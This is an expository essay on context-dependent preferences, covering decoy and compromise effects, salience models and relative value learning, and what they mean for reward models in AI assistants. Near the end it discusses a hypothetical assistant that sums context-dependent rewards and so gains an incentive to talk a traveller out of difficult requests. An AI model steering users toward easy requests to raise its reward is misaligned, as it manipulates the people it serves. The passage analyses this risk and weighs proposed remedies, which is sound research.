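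A change in the odds between two options is weaker evidence of menu dependence than a rise in an existing option's share. Suppose half of all travellers prefer JetBlue and half prefer Delta, and Delta adds a second flight ten minutes after its first. If Delta's customers split evenly, the shares are 50%, 25% and 25%. The odds of choosing JetBlue over the original Delta flight have doubled, although nobody has changed their ranking of the airlines. But if each person's ranking is fixed, a new option cannot raise an existing option's share, because it can only take choices away. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, note that several newer models had dropped constant odds to account for similar products but had kept regularity, the rule that a new option cannot raise an existing option's share. They quote the psychologist Duncan Luce, who wrote in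 1977 that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that experiments had not refuted.

### Menus that inform, and menus that change the act

In a 1957 book with Howard Raiffa, Luce had already described a reasonable person who breaks the single-choice version of the assumption. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009) retell the story in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant is offered steak or fish and orders fish. The waiter then says that frog's legs and fried snails are also available, and the diner switches to steak. In this diner's experience, only good restaurants serve frog's legs and snails, and only a good restaurant can be trusted to cook a steak well.

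Sen (1993) added more examples in *Internal Consistency of Choice*. A guest at a party takes a pear from a tray that holds several pears and one apple, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. The guest prefers apples but thinks it rude to take the last one. In another example, a woman accepts a man's invitation to coffee a few hours after meeting him. When he adds that they could also smoke marijuana, she goes home, because she has learned something about him from the offer.

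Bhattacharyya and colleagues separate these cases by asking whether we can state the person's concern without mentioning the other options. The diner wants a well-cooked steak, and the menu is just evidence about the kitchen. A learner could represent this with a score for steak that depends on the restaurant's quality, hidden context that the menu partly reveals. The guest cares whether an apple is the last one, which depends on what else is on the tray, so the learner needs the tray's contents as an input, however much it has learned about apples.

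Fairness, like manners, can make a preference depend on which other options are available. In another of Luce and Raiffa's examples, an arbitrator divides gains between two people and considers how far each falls short of the best they could have got. If one person's best outcomes become unavailable, that person has less to be disappointed about, so the arbitrator moves the division in the other's favour, even though the arbitrator would never have chosen the outcomes that were removed.

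### Decoys and compromises

Marketing researchers have found menu dependence where the extra option seems to bring no information and raise no question of manners. Huber and colleagues asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, films and television sets, each described by two numbers. In one version of the beer question, the options were:

- a "target" at $1.80 a six-pack, with a quality rating of 50;
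- a "competitor" at $2.60, with a rating of 70;
- a "decoy" at $1.80, with a rating of 40.

The target dominates the decoy, meaning it is at least as good on both attributes and better on one. The competitor costs more than the decoy, so it doesn't dominate the decoy. Students almost never chose the decoy, but adding one raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average, and the share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons. This increase, called the attraction effect, violates regularity.

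The gain averaged 13 points when the decoy was worse than the target on the target's weaker attribute, like the beer rated 40, but only 4 points when it was worse on the stronger one, like a beer at $2.20 rated 50. Decoys that were even worse on the weaker attribute, like a beer rated 30, worked no better than those like the beer rated 40. This counts against the explanation that a decoy works by stretching the range of quality and making the gap between 50 and 70 seem smaller, because a beer rated 30 stretches the range further.

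These comparisons were between groups of students. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the target's share fell from 56% to 53%. Huber and colleagues suggest that many students repeated their earlier answers. Still, the effect may be much smaller for a learner that follows one person than it was in the group comparisons.

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, proposed that people who can't decide look for a choice they can justify. A decoy, which is plainly worse than the target, gives them a reason to choose the target. Simonson gave 372 students similar questions and told some of them that the class would evaluate their choices. When the options were a $1.90 beer and a higher-quality $2.80 beer, 31% chose the cheaper one. Its share rose to 43% when a third beer worse than it was added, and fell to 19% when the third beer was instead worse than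 the $2.80 one. Across two beers and two cars, a brand's share was about 24 percentage points higher with its own decoy than with its rival's among students who expected confidentiality, and about 41 points higher among those who expected the class to evaluate their choices.

By the same reasoning, a middle option should be easy to defend, because it gives up neither attribute entirely. Simonson found this compromise effect too. In one question, students chose between a calculator battery that lasts 12 hours with a 2% chance of corrosion and one that lasts 14 hours with a 4% chance. They also saw a third battery that they could not choose. When the third battery lasted 10 hours with no chance of corrosion, which put the 12-hour battery in the middle, 66% chose the 12-hour one. When it lasted 16 hours with a 6% chance of corrosion, only 40% did. Across five product categories, being in the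 middle raised an option's share by an average of 17.5 percentage points, and nine of the 11 gains were statistically significant. Expecting an audience made little difference this time, which weakens the explanation that people choose middle options because they are easier to justify to others.

Tversky and Simonson (1993), in *Context-Dependent Preferences*, model such findings by giving each option a value that depends on its context and is the sum of two parts. The first part scores the option's attributes with weights that depend on the background, such as options the person met earlier. The second compares the option with each other option on the current menu. A decoy raises the second part of the target's value because the target compares well with it.

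The two researchers had also described a "trade-off contrast", which Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, illustrate with three cars:

| Car | Miles per gallon | Price | Cost of each extra mile per gallon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | $25,000 | |
| B | 35 | $35,000 | $1,000, compared with A |
| C | 36 | $42,000 | $7,000, compared with B |

A buyer choosing between only A and B may not know whether $1,000 is a good price for an extra mile per gallon. Adding C makes that price look cheap. The buyer's view of the trade-off between money and fuel has changed, even though A and B are the same as before.

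### Does the attraction effect survive outside tables of numbers?

Working out such a rate requires numbers, and Frederick and colleagues suspected that the attraction effect does too. They ran 19 studies, each with between 68 and 681 participants, in which people could see, taste or otherwise recognise at least one attribute without being given a rating for it. None showed an attraction effect. In one study, people tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid, and adding a half-strength grape drink to the options lowered the share who chose normal grape from 53% to 39%. The only clearly significant change in any of the studies was also a fall, from 70% to 52%, in the share who chose a bottled water when a decoy with an unappealing name was added. Psychologists now call such a fall a repulsion effect.

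Their next studies varied only how the chances were shown. In one, 507 people chose between a 73% chance of $197 and a 28% chance of $516. The decoy was a 23% chance of $507. When the chances appeared as numbers, the decoy doubled the share of people choosing the $516 gamble from 14% to 28%. When they appeared as the shaded part of a wheel, the share barely moved, from 24% to 26%. In a repeat with 791 people and smaller prizes, the share rose from 21% to 37% with numbers and from 34% to 35% with wheels. A third study found that people could read the wheels fairly accurately, with average estimates of 71% for a true 73% and 28% for a true 28%.

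Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, tried 91 times to produce the effect across 23 kinds of product. Only 11 attempts produced it reliably, though it had seemed dependable before. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions both made the effect smaller.

One answer to this is that people already have tastes in Kool-Aid, and Simonson had expected reasons to matter mainly when people have trouble deciding from the attributes alone. Another is that the effect is not confined to hypothetical purchases. Simonson cites two studies that found it when participants played one of their chosen gambles for money. Neither answer explains why a shaded wheel should remove the effect from otherwise identical gambles.

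More recent work has mostly tried to identify when the effect appears. *Factors that promote the repulsion effect in preferential choice* describes the effect as fairly robust but dependent on the stimuli and the task, appearing often with numerical attributes, usually more weakly with pictures, and sometimes in reverse. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) also treats the conditions under which the effect occurs as the open question.

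For a program that learns from bookings, the risk depends on whether the attributes are numbers. Fares, journey times and review scores all are, so a list that trades one against another resembles the questions that produced the effect. A choice between airline names resembles them less. Of the 19 studies, the one closest to our traveller's choice offered 681 people milk at $2.50 or a branded orange juice at $3.95. Adding a shop-brand juice at $3.75 barely changed the branded juice's share, which went from 41% to 39%. A decoy flight is therefore more likely to distort what the program learns about how much the traveller values an hour than what it learns about how much they value flying JetBlue.

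### Should a learner filter menu effects out?

It is tempting to treat all menu dependence as error. The argument goes like this:

1. A person has one ranking of the options, which is the same on every menu.
2. An option that the person doesn't take changes neither the other options nor what the person knows about them.
3. So if adding such an option changes the person's choice among the others, at least one of the choices departs from the ranking.
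4. A system acting for the person should follow the ranking, so it should filter the departures out.

Sen's guest is a counterexample to the premise that a person has one ranking of fruit for every menu. The guest ranks an apple above a pear, but below it when the apple is the last one on the tray, and endorses both rankings. A household robot that ignored this difference would hand its owner the last apple in front of the other guests. The diner is a counterexample to the next premise, because seeing frog's legs on the menu changed what the diner believed about the steak.

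A defender of the argument can accept this and restrict it to decoys. Srivastava and Schrater (2012), in *Rational inference of relative preferences*, deny that even decoys are a safe case. They start from the idea that people don't have direct access to how much each option is worth to them. What people remember is which options turned out well in which company, so the current menu is evidence about which of those memories apply. In the later version of the model, Srivastava and Schrater (2015), in *Learning What to Want*, define the desirability of option x on menu o as

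R(x) = Σ p(r | x, c) p(x | c) p(c | o) / Σ p(x | c) p(c | o)

Both sums run over the remembered contexts c. The term p(r | x, c) is how often x was acceptable in context c, p(x | c) is how often x was available there, and p(c | o) is how likely the current menu is to bring that context to mind. The result is a weighted average of how often x was acceptable in those contexts, and changing the menu changes the weights.

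Their worked example is the diner, with salmon as the fish. In cheap restaurants, salmon has a desirability of 0.7 and steak 0.3, and in good restaurants the figures are the other way round. If p is the chance that this restaurant is cheap and both dishes are always available, then

R(salmon) = 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p)
R(steak) = 0.3p + 0.7(1 − p)

A diner who is sure that the place is cheap orders salmon. If seeing frog's legs on the menu lowers p, the probability that the place is cheap, to 0.2, salmon falls to 0.38, steak rises to 0.62 and the diner switches. Srivastava and Schrater explain the attraction effect in the same way. The decoy reminds people of a context in which the target did well, and this counts as extra evidence for the target. A person who is unsure of their own values could therefore be reasoning correctly when a decoy changes their choice.

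The model shows that a menu effect doesn't have to be a mistake, but the experiments give reasons to doubt that it explains the decoy effect. If a poor gamble were useful evidence about the worth of a better one, it should have been just as useful when people saw the chances on a wheel, since they read the wheels accurately. Srivastava and Schrater could reply that wheels and numbers bring different memories to mind, but that would need separate evidence. The compromise effect is harder to judge. *Extending Compromise Models* notes that shoppers may use a menu to infer what else is on the market and what other people like, and that researchers disagree about whether the effect comes from such inferences or from a bias. In Simonson's study, the students already knew the range of each attribute on the market, so a third option could tell them little about it. They could still have assumed that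 the middle option was the popular one.

Even if decoy effects are errors, a learner still has to work out which choice was mistaken. The $1.90 beer took 31% of choices on the two-beer menu, and 19% or 43% on the three-beer menus, depending on the third beer. The 31% may not be a neutral baseline, since it also came from a particular menu, and the people choosing perhaps had little idea what ten points of quality were worth. To filter out the errors, the learner needs an account of how the menu affects people's choices and of what they would choose if it had no effect.

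### Describing the option more fully

Economists can handle Sen's guest more simply by treating "an apple" and "the last apple" as different options. The guest then has an ordinary fixed ranking, with an apple above a pear and a pear above the last apple.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues turn this into a general method. For each option, we group together the menus from which taking that option is the same act in every respect that matters to the person. Each pair of an option and a group then counts as a new option. They prove that the redescribed choices can satisfy all the standard consistency conditions even when the original choices violate the weakest of them.

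It is difficult to decide how finely to group menus. Putting every menu in one group leaves the options as they were. If every menu gets its own group, "an apple from a tray with one apple and ten pears" is a different option from "an apple from a tray with one apple and nine pears". No option then appears on more than one menu, so no choices can conflict. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that this makes the consistency conditions uninteresting, because violating them is logically impossible.

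The same thing happens to a learner that takes the whole menu as an input. A utility function u(x, c) of an option and its context can seemingly represent the diner if it gives fish 1 and steak 0 on the short menu, and fish 0 and steak 1 on the long one. Srivastava and Schrater claim that no such function exists, which seems to be wrong. But this function fits the diner only because a function of this form could fit anyone, and it predicts nothing about a third menu.

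A learner can do better by adding features that recur across menus. A feature such as "last of its kind" predicts that the guest will also leave the last pear and the last peach, and the guest's choices from new trays can prove this wrong. It also makes the trade-off compensatory, meaning that a strong enough liking for a fruit can outweigh the guest's manners. Bhattacharyya and colleagues object to an earlier proposal that treats the last fruit as unavailable to a polite guest, because someone who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years may take the last mango, though they would leave the last pear. Suppose the guest values a mango at 10, an apple at 4 and a pear at 3, and being the last of its kind lowers a fruit's value by 2. With plenty of pears left, the guest would choose a pear over the last apple, which is worth 2, but would choose the last mango, which is worth 8, over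 a pear.

However, predictive accuracy can't determine which features should be included. Simonson fitted a model of this type to the beer and car choices that included both each option's utility from its attributes and whether it dominated another option on the menu. Dominating another option multiplied the odds of being chosen by about 3.2, or by about 5 when students expected to have to justify their choices. "Better than something else on the list" thus recurs across menus and predicts choices, just like "last of its kind". But few travellers would want an assistant to pay more for a flight because the page also listed a worse one.

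Sen argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's aims, values or norms. Bhattacharyya and colleagues agree that their method does not solve this problem, because someone has to decide which differences between menus matter before the method can be used. A learner could ask the guest why they left the apple. If it has only the choices, it can learn that the menu affects what the guest chooses, but not whether it should respect that effect.

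### Menus in value learning

The two-reply comparisons behind many reward models can't show how a third reply would have affected the judge's preference. When judges pick the best of several replies, the assumption of independence can lead to wrong predictions even if every judge has a fixed ranking. Suppose half the judges prefer short replies and half prefer long ones, and each sees one short reply and two nearly identical long ones. The short reply gets 50% of the choices and each long reply gets 25%. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices scores the short reply higher by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.7 points. It then predicts that the short reply would win 67% of direct comparisons with either long one, but the true figure is 50%. Two-reply comparisons would have avoided this error.

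A learner can also be wrong about which options were available. Suppose JetBlue was sold out for 40 of a traveller's 100 trips, and the traveller chose it for 45 of the other 60. When both airlines were available, the odds were 3 to 1 for JetBlue, a lead of 1.1 points. A learner that assumes both were always available counts 45 choices of JetBlue against 55 of Delta, and concludes that the traveller slightly prefers Delta. Leaving out an option that was available is less harmful if independence holds, because the odds between the remaining options don't depend on the missing one. But if decoys affect the traveller's choices, the record should include even the flights that nobody books.

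De Peuter and colleagues have built menu effects into the learner. In their model, which adapts earlier work in cognitive science, a person has a fixed utility for each option but only a noisy impression of it. The person also compares the options on each attribute, judging one value higher, lower or about the same as another, sometimes wrongly. The person then chooses the option with the highest expected utility given all this evidence. A decoy can affect the choice because each comparison with it gives the person more evidence about the target. The learner infers the utilities and the amount of noise from the person's choices. Exact calculation would take too long, so De Peuter and colleagues train one neural network to estimate the person's expected utilities and another to predict the choices.

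They compared this model, CRCS, with the Bradley-Terry model and with an older one, LCL, in which the weight on each attribute shifts with the average attributes of the menu. LC-CRCS combines CRCS and LCL. The figures below are sums of −log p, where p is the probability a model gave to the option a person chose, so lower is better.

| Choices | Bradley-Terry | LCL | CRCS | LC-CRCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
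| Three hotels, by price and rating | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Two voting districts, by compactness | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Six hypothetical cars, with 21 features | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Three rental properties, by value for money | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

Every model in the table that allows for context beats Bradley-Terry on all four sets. But another context model, not in the table, did no better than Bradley-Terry on any of them. It compares options only on the attributes that vary most across the menu. The gains are modest, and they don't all concern menus. The district data contain only pairs, so the improvement there must come from how people compare two options. Researchers designed the hotel and property menus to bring out context effects. The car menus weren't designed for this, and on them the best model improves on Bradley-Terry by less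 than 2%.

De Peuter and colleagues take the filtering view, assuming that the menu affects choices but not utilities. This suits the property task because participants had already said what they thought each property was worth and were asked to rank the properties by value for money, so the right answer didn't depend on the menu. No such answer is recorded for Sen's guest. Unless the model's inputs include whether a fruit is the last of its kind, it can only treat the guest's manners as noise or as a bias in how the guest compares fruit.

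## Preferences that change with circumstances and with the person's state

"I fly JetBlue when the prices are close" leaves open what counts as close. A $30 gap may seem large between two flights at about $200 and trivial between two at about $2,000, even though $30 buys the same amount in both cases. A traveller who feels this way doesn't give $30 the same weight at every fare, as an ordinary trade-off would, so a program that has learned only from their cheap bookings may mispredict which expensive flights they would choose.

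### Five dollars off a calculator

In 1981 Tversky and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine buying a jacket and a calculator, one for $125 and the other for $15. The salesman says the calculator is $5 cheaper at another branch, a 20-minute drive away. When the calculator was the $15 item, 68% of 93 people said they would make the trip. When it was the $125 item, 29% of 88 people did. In both versions the total bill was $140 and the trip saved $5.

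The drive there and back takes 40 minutes, so the trip pays $7.50 an hour. Someone who puts a fixed value on their time should therefore give the same answer in either version. A learner that assumed a fixed value would infer that 68% of the first group, but only 29% of the second, valued their time at less than $7.50 an hour.

*Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) repeated the test with 7,228 people, using updated prices and changing the items to a vase and a wall hanging. This time 49% would travel for the discount on the cheap item and 32% for the one on the expensive item. The odds of making the trip were about twice as high for the cheap item, compared with five times as high in 1981, so the effect is real but much smaller than it first appeared. FORRT's entry on *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, in an online atlas of replications, lists three more successful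 replications of the 1981 paper, but those tested other effects.

Shop prices show a similar pattern. The economists Pratt, Wise and Zeckhauser found that when one product cost twice as much as another on average, its price varied about 1.86 times as much from shop to shop. If shoppers searched equally hard for every dollar, every product's price should vary by roughly the same dollar amount. Tversky and Kahneman took this as a sign that people try about as hard to get $5 off a $50 item as to get $15 off a $150 one.

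### When $30 stops mattering

Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2013), in *Salience and Consumer Choice*, explain such effects by attention. In their model, a buyer gives extra weight to whichever attribute of a product stands out most from the average. One formula they use for how much an attribute stands out, its salience, is

σ(a, ā) = |a − ā| / (a + ā)

where a is the product's price or quality and ā is the average across the available products. Quality is also in dollars, as the amount the product is worth to the buyer. The less salient of the two attributes then has its weight multiplied by δ, a number between 0 and 1, relative to the other.

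Suppose the traveller has to get to a wedding and values the Delta flight at $400 and the JetBlue flight at $430. On an ordinary day, Delta charges $200 and JetBlue charges $230. On a holiday weekend, both fares are $1,800 higher.

| | Ordinary day | Holiday weekend |
|---|---|---|
| Fares (Delta, JetBlue) | $200, $230 | $2,000, $2,030 |
| Salience of JetBlue's fare | 15/445 = 0.034 | 15/4,045 = 0.004 |
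| Salience of JetBlue's quality | 15/845 = 0.018 | 15/845 = 0.018 |
| What stands out | fare | quality |
| Choice | Delta | JetBlue |

(Delta's fare and quality rank the same way.) If δ is 0.8, JetBlue's $30 quality advantage counts for only $24 on the ordinary day, less than the $30 extra fare. On the holiday weekend, the extra fare counts for only $24, less than the quality advantage. A traveller whose attention didn't shift would be indifferent both times.

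The calculation assumes that quality stays fixed while the fares rise. If the expensive flights were long-haul ones worth $2,500 and $2,530, the fare would stand out more than quality at $2,000 too (0.0037 against 0.0030), and the traveller would pick Delta. So the model doesn't imply that people always ignore $30 on a $2,000 ticket. Applying the model also requires knowing what the whole flight is worth to the traveller, which booking records don't show directly.

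Bordalo and colleagues also include in the average the prices that a buyer expected to see. Their model predicts that buyers care little about price differences when they expected high prices, but a lot when high prices surprise them. They cite a study by Hastings and Shapiro, who found that many drivers switch to a lower grade of petrol when prices rise, a shift that their reduced spending power can hardly explain. Two travellers who see the same $2,000 fares could therefore react in opposite ways if only one of them knew about the holiday. A log of every fare on the page would still omit the fare each traveller expected, so this is another case of hidden context.

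Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2019), in *A Model of Relative Thinking*, start from the spread of prices instead of their level. In their model, the value of an option x is

U(x) = Σ w(Δₖ) × uₖ(x), summed over the attributes k

where uₖ(x) is the ordinary value of attribute k and Δₖ is the range of that value across the options. The weight w falls as the range widens, but slowly enough that w × Δ still rises. Their own example is a flight-search site. Paying extra for convenience feels more costly when the fares run from $400 to $450 than when they run from $200 to $800.

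When the page shows only two flights, the range of fares is $30 whether they cost about $200 or about $2,000, so this model predicts no difference between the two cases. It predicts a difference if expensive routes have a wider spread of fares. "Close" then means close relative to the other fares shown.

To isolate the effect of spread, Bushong and colleagues asked people to imagine shopping for a phone. One group expected to pay between $490 and $510 and the other between $190 and $810. The first group also expected a wider range of shopping times. Both groups then learned that the phone cost exactly $500 and that they had spent 30 minutes shopping. As the model predicts, the first group was more willing to fill in a 15-minute survey to save $5. The price level can't explain the difference, because both ranges centre on $500.

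Economists have also proposed the opposite effect, in which a wide range of prices draws attention to price and makes it count for more. Somerville (2020), in *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, tested both theories in a laboratory by varying the prices of better and worse versions of several products, and the results favoured relative thinking. A booking program needs the whole list of fares to model either effect, not just the gap between two flights.

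### If-then profiles

People also behave differently depending on who they are with and what has just happened to them. In the 1990s the personality psychologists Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed describing a person by a profile of "if-then" statements. For example, a boy might shout if another child teases him, but do as he is told if an adult warns him. Psychologists had long known that how aggressive or sociable someone is in one situation only weakly predicts how they act in another, and some doubted that stable traits existed. Mischel and Shoda answered that the variation is itself stable, because a person acts in much the same way each time a given situation comes up.

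They tested this with their colleague Jack Wright at a residential summer camp. Observers recorded how children behaved in five kinds of situation, including being teased by another child and being praised, warned or punished by an adult. The researchers compared each child with the other children in the same situation, and checked whether the child's pattern across situations on one set of occasions matched the pattern on another. Many children had recognisable patterns. One child might be unusually aggressive when an adult warned them, and another when other children approached them in a friendly way. The match was closer for some children and some kinds of behaviour than for others.

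If a learner's records omit the situation in which a person acted, that situation becomes hidden context. Two children who each shout in 20 of 100 difficult encounters look the same on average, even if one shouts only at other children and the other only at adults. Similarly, a traveller may fly JetBlue when a client pays but take the cheapest flight when their family pays.

A profile describes what someone reliably does, and a reliable reaction isn't necessarily a preference. The boy may wish he didn't shout when other children tease him. If a reaction to a condition is stable, a learner has good reason to include the condition when predicting behaviour, but weaker reason to act on it for the person's benefit.

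### Values that people learn by comparison

The traveller can forget what a preference depended on before any program is involved. Suppose they came to like JetBlue on a route where the only other airline was usually late. They may have learned how good JetBlue is, which psychologists call its absolute value, or only that it was better than the alternative, which is a relative value. They would say "I like JetBlue" in both cases, but the relative value is a poor guide on a route with better competitors.

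In *Training diversity promotes absolute-value-guided choice*, Solomyak, Sharp and Eldar (2022) tested whether people learn absolute or relative values. Over ten days, 27 people played a game on their phones in which they chose between pairs of pictures. Each picture paid out a coin with a fixed probability of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which the players had to discover by trial and error. They learned about three pictures at a time in some games and six at a time in others. The researchers later paired pictures that players had learned about separately. Players who had learned absolute values would find these new pairs as easy as the old ones, while those who had learned relative values would make mistakes, because a mediocre picture can seem good after being paired with bad ones.

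After learning about three pictures at a time, players were 7 percentage points less accurate on new pairs than on familiar ones. After learning about six, the difference was about 1 point, which could easily be chance. When two pictures had paid out about equally often, players who had learned about three at a time chose the one that had beaten its original rivals 63% of the time, compared with 49% after learning about six. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance. A fuller analysis that included the players' other choices gave clearer evidence that learning about six pictures reduced the influence of the rivals' payouts.

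Variety spread over time didn't have the same benefit. Players generalised no better when a picture appeared against one set of alternatives in one session and a different set in another. If the finding carries over from pictures to airlines, which is a big assumption, a traveller who has compared six airlines in the same few months will give opinions that generalise better than those of a traveller who has known the same six two at a time.

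Relative learning helps when the best available outcome is to avoid a loss. Someone who avoids losing a coin receives nothing, so a learner that counts only coins isn't rewarded for doing so. *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning* (2015) describes a model that tracks the average outcome in each context and subtracts it from each outcome. If the average is a loss of half a coin, losing nothing counts as a gain of half a coin. People in the experiment learned to avoid losses as well as they learned to win rewards, which this model predicts and a model of absolute values doesn't. When they later judged the options outside the contexts where they had learned them, their judgements had the biases that relative values would cause.

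Other animals make similar comparisons. *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making* (2017) cites an experiment in which honeybees trained to expect a 50% sugar solution were more likely to abandon a 20% solution than bees that had only ever had the 20% one.

However, people may be judging an outcome against their own goals rather than against the other options. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, note that getting $1 feels much better when the possibilities were $0 and $1 than when they were $1 and $10. One explanation is that people rescale each outcome to the range of what was available. Molinaro and Collins suggest that people's goals explain much of the effect, so that $1 feels good because it meets the goal of getting the better outcome. If so, a learner would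 need to know what the person was trying to achieve as well as what else they could have had.

### Oranges after a week of apples

AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong distinguishes conditions about a person's circumstances and past experience from conditions about facts. His example of the first kind is someone who prefers oranges if and only if they have been eating apples all week.

An ordinary utility function can represent this if it takes the past week as an input. Say an apple is worth 5 points, minus one for each apple since the last orange, and an orange is always worth half a point. The person then eats five apples, then an orange, and starts again. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices with only the fruit as its input scores apples higher by the natural logarithm of 5, about 1.6. A household robot that always buys the higher-scoring fruit will therefore buy apples forever,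 causing boredom that the model doesn't account for.

The standard reward function in machine learning scores each moment separately and adds up the scores, so it can reflect the past only if the description of each moment includes the relevant history. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that without this history, the function can't easily represent a wish to keep a promise or a wish for variety.

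Asking the person in advance doesn't always help. Armstrong imagines someone who wants apples today and will want oranges tomorrow, but wrongly expects to still want apples. He considers this a strong practical argument for assessing preferences over time rather than at a single moment.

Armstrong's second kind of condition concerns facts, including facts about arguments. One example is "I'd want to believe X if there are strong arguments for X", and another is wanting to give up a cause if putting it into practice leads to disasters. Preferences of this kind resemble Sen's non-basic judgements, which a change in the facts can overturn. Many are also meta-preferences, meaning preferences about one's own beliefs and preferences. Armstrong thinks most meta-preferences are conditional, and some have awkward conditions. Someone might want to keep believing X despite strong evidence against it,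 but to drop it if most of their friends did.

Whether a preference counts as conditional often depends on how it is worded. Armstrong compares "I love chocolate" with "I love delicious things", said by someone who finds chocolate delicious. The two are equivalent until the manufacturer changes the recipe. A learner that stored the first would keep buying the chocolate, while one that stored the second would have a reason to check whether the person still finds it delicious.

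People can also have meta-preferences about changes in their tastes. Armstrong's examples are wanting to be able to follow different tastes at different times and, more formally, a desire for variety and exploration. In theory, a learner that knew of such a wish could ask only once and still allow for the person wanting an orange tomorrow, even if the person wrongly expects to want an apple.

### Which conditions should a learner honour?

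Nobody would want a fruit-buying robot to stop them from wanting an orange. Caring more about saving $5 because a calculator is cheap is harder to defend. One natural policy is to remove a condition on a preference if the person would reject that condition after seeing its effect.

There is a good case for this policy. Tversky and Kahneman observed that people usually don't notice how the description of a choice affects them, and would prefer that it didn't. In another of their questions, 88% of people who imagined losing a $10 bill on the way to the theatre said they would still pay $10 for a ticket, but only 46% of those who imagined losing a $10 ticket said they would buy another. They thought comparing the two versions might show people which way of looking at the choice was better. Bushong and colleagues think the range of prices can change what people choose without changing how much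 they enjoy it. If so, an assistant that imitates the habit spends the traveller's money for no benefit. It might also buy things the traveller would refuse if they were sold separately. Bordalo and colleagues give an old example of a car buyer who would rather pay $17,500 for a car with a radio than $17,000 for one without, but who wouldn't pay $500 for the radio after agreeing to buy the car.

However, disowning a condition doesn't settle what should replace it. Our traveller may agree that $30 is worth the same at any fare. But with the numbers above, they would pay up to $24 extra for JetBlue when the fare stands out and up to $37.50 when quality does, and noticing the inconsistency doesn't settle whether to use either figure or something in between. Tversky and Kahneman found the same difficulty in some of their own problems, where it isn't obvious which preference to give up. They add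 that the way people look at a choice sometimes changes how they experience the result, in which case a correction could make someone worse off.

Asking people for reasons is also a biased test, because it would remove any whim they can't justify but still want to follow. And if meta-preferences are conditional too, whether someone disowns a habit may depend on when we ask and what they have just read.

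A choice that looks like a mistake may reflect a sensible condition that is missing from the learner's data. Expensive flights tend to be long, and a traveller may gladly pay more for a comfortable airline on a ten-hour flight. If the data include only fares and airlines, the learner can't distinguish paying for comfort from a habit of ignoring an extra $30 on a large bill. Short flights on holiday weekends could help distinguish the two, because fares are high but comfort matters no more than usual. A learner that corrected the pattern without checking might remove a condition that the traveller would defend.

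It therefore seems better to learn the condition before deciding whether to act on it. A model that takes the general level of fares as an input can predict that the traveller will ignore a $30 difference on a $2,000 ticket, and an assistant can then ask whether to do the same. An assistant whose model lacks that input cannot follow the habit or correct it.

### The argument against a single reward

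Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude, more radically, that a broadly capable assistant shouldn't have a person's preferences as its target at all. They suggest modelling a decision in three steps, in which people evaluate the options by separate values such as comfort and cost, weigh those values in a way that depends on the context, and then decide. Preferences result from this weighing, so a reward model trained on preferences from one context captures one way of weighing values, which may not apply in another.

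The judgements that train reward models are also narrower than the word "preference" suggests. People comparing two replies usually judge something specific, such as how well each follows the instructions, rather than what is good for the user overall. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore expect the resulting model to be a reasonable guide within its context but an unreliable one outside it. People may also sometimes have no settled way to weigh their values, such as when choosing between staying in a poor democracy and emigrating to a rich country without political freedom. Giving each option a single score always ranks or ties them, even if the person does neither.

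They accept scores in some settings. One of their examples is travel planning, where people usually know how to trade time against comfort, so a learned reward can be appropriate. They object to using that reward across a person's life.

A defender of reward learning can answer that the context should simply be another input. Instead of R(s), which scores a situation s, the system would learn R(s, c), which scores it in context c. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that this may be adequate for systems with a limited job, but see a danger in a capable assistant that adds up its rewards over time:

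U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T)

Suppose such an assistant gets 9 points when the traveller asks for any cheap flight and it finds one, but only 5 when the traveller asks for a quiet row on a nonstop JetBlue flight, because it seldom finds a perfect match. The total is higher if the traveller makes only easy requests, so an assistant that maximises it has an incentive to talk them out of difficult ones.

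Their proposed remedy is to leave some outcomes unranked. The assistant would compare two courses of events only if the same contexts occur in both at the same times. It would still prefer a better answer to a difficult request over a worse one, but would have no preference between a month of difficult requests and a month of easy ones. They admit it is still unclear how to build this in at scale.

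The danger also depends on how the system adds up its rewards and on what it can influence. A program that handles one booking and then stops gets no extra reward by changing the next request. For a longer-running assistant, developers could try to balance the rewards, for instance by subtracting 4 points from the reward for every easy request. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow that this, or keeping the system uncertain about the rewards, might work. Their argument is a good reason to be careful about how a reward depends on context, but it doesn't show that such a reward must fail.

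An assistant that aims at what the traveller would want if better informed can handle many of Armstrong's conditions about facts. But this standard doesn't determine which preferences to follow when someone's values change through drift or a deliberate decision, because neither the earlier nor the later preferences need be better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant, one that respects the person's values, leaves them room to change, and avoids unwarranted extrapolation of preferences from one context to another.

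This changes the target, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that the assistant still has to learn what each user prefers. A good assistant wouldn't assume that "I like JetBlue" applies when JetBlue costs $150 more, and wouldn't ask the traveller about it when JetBlue costs $5 more. To know at what price difference between $5 and $150 it should start asking, it needs at least a rough estimate of the condition that the traveller left out.

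## Inferring a condition from what people say

When a traveller says "the JetBlue flight" instead of "the expensive flight", the wording gives some evidence, beyond the choice itself, of what mattered to them. It might also help a program find the condition that "I like JetBlue" depends on.

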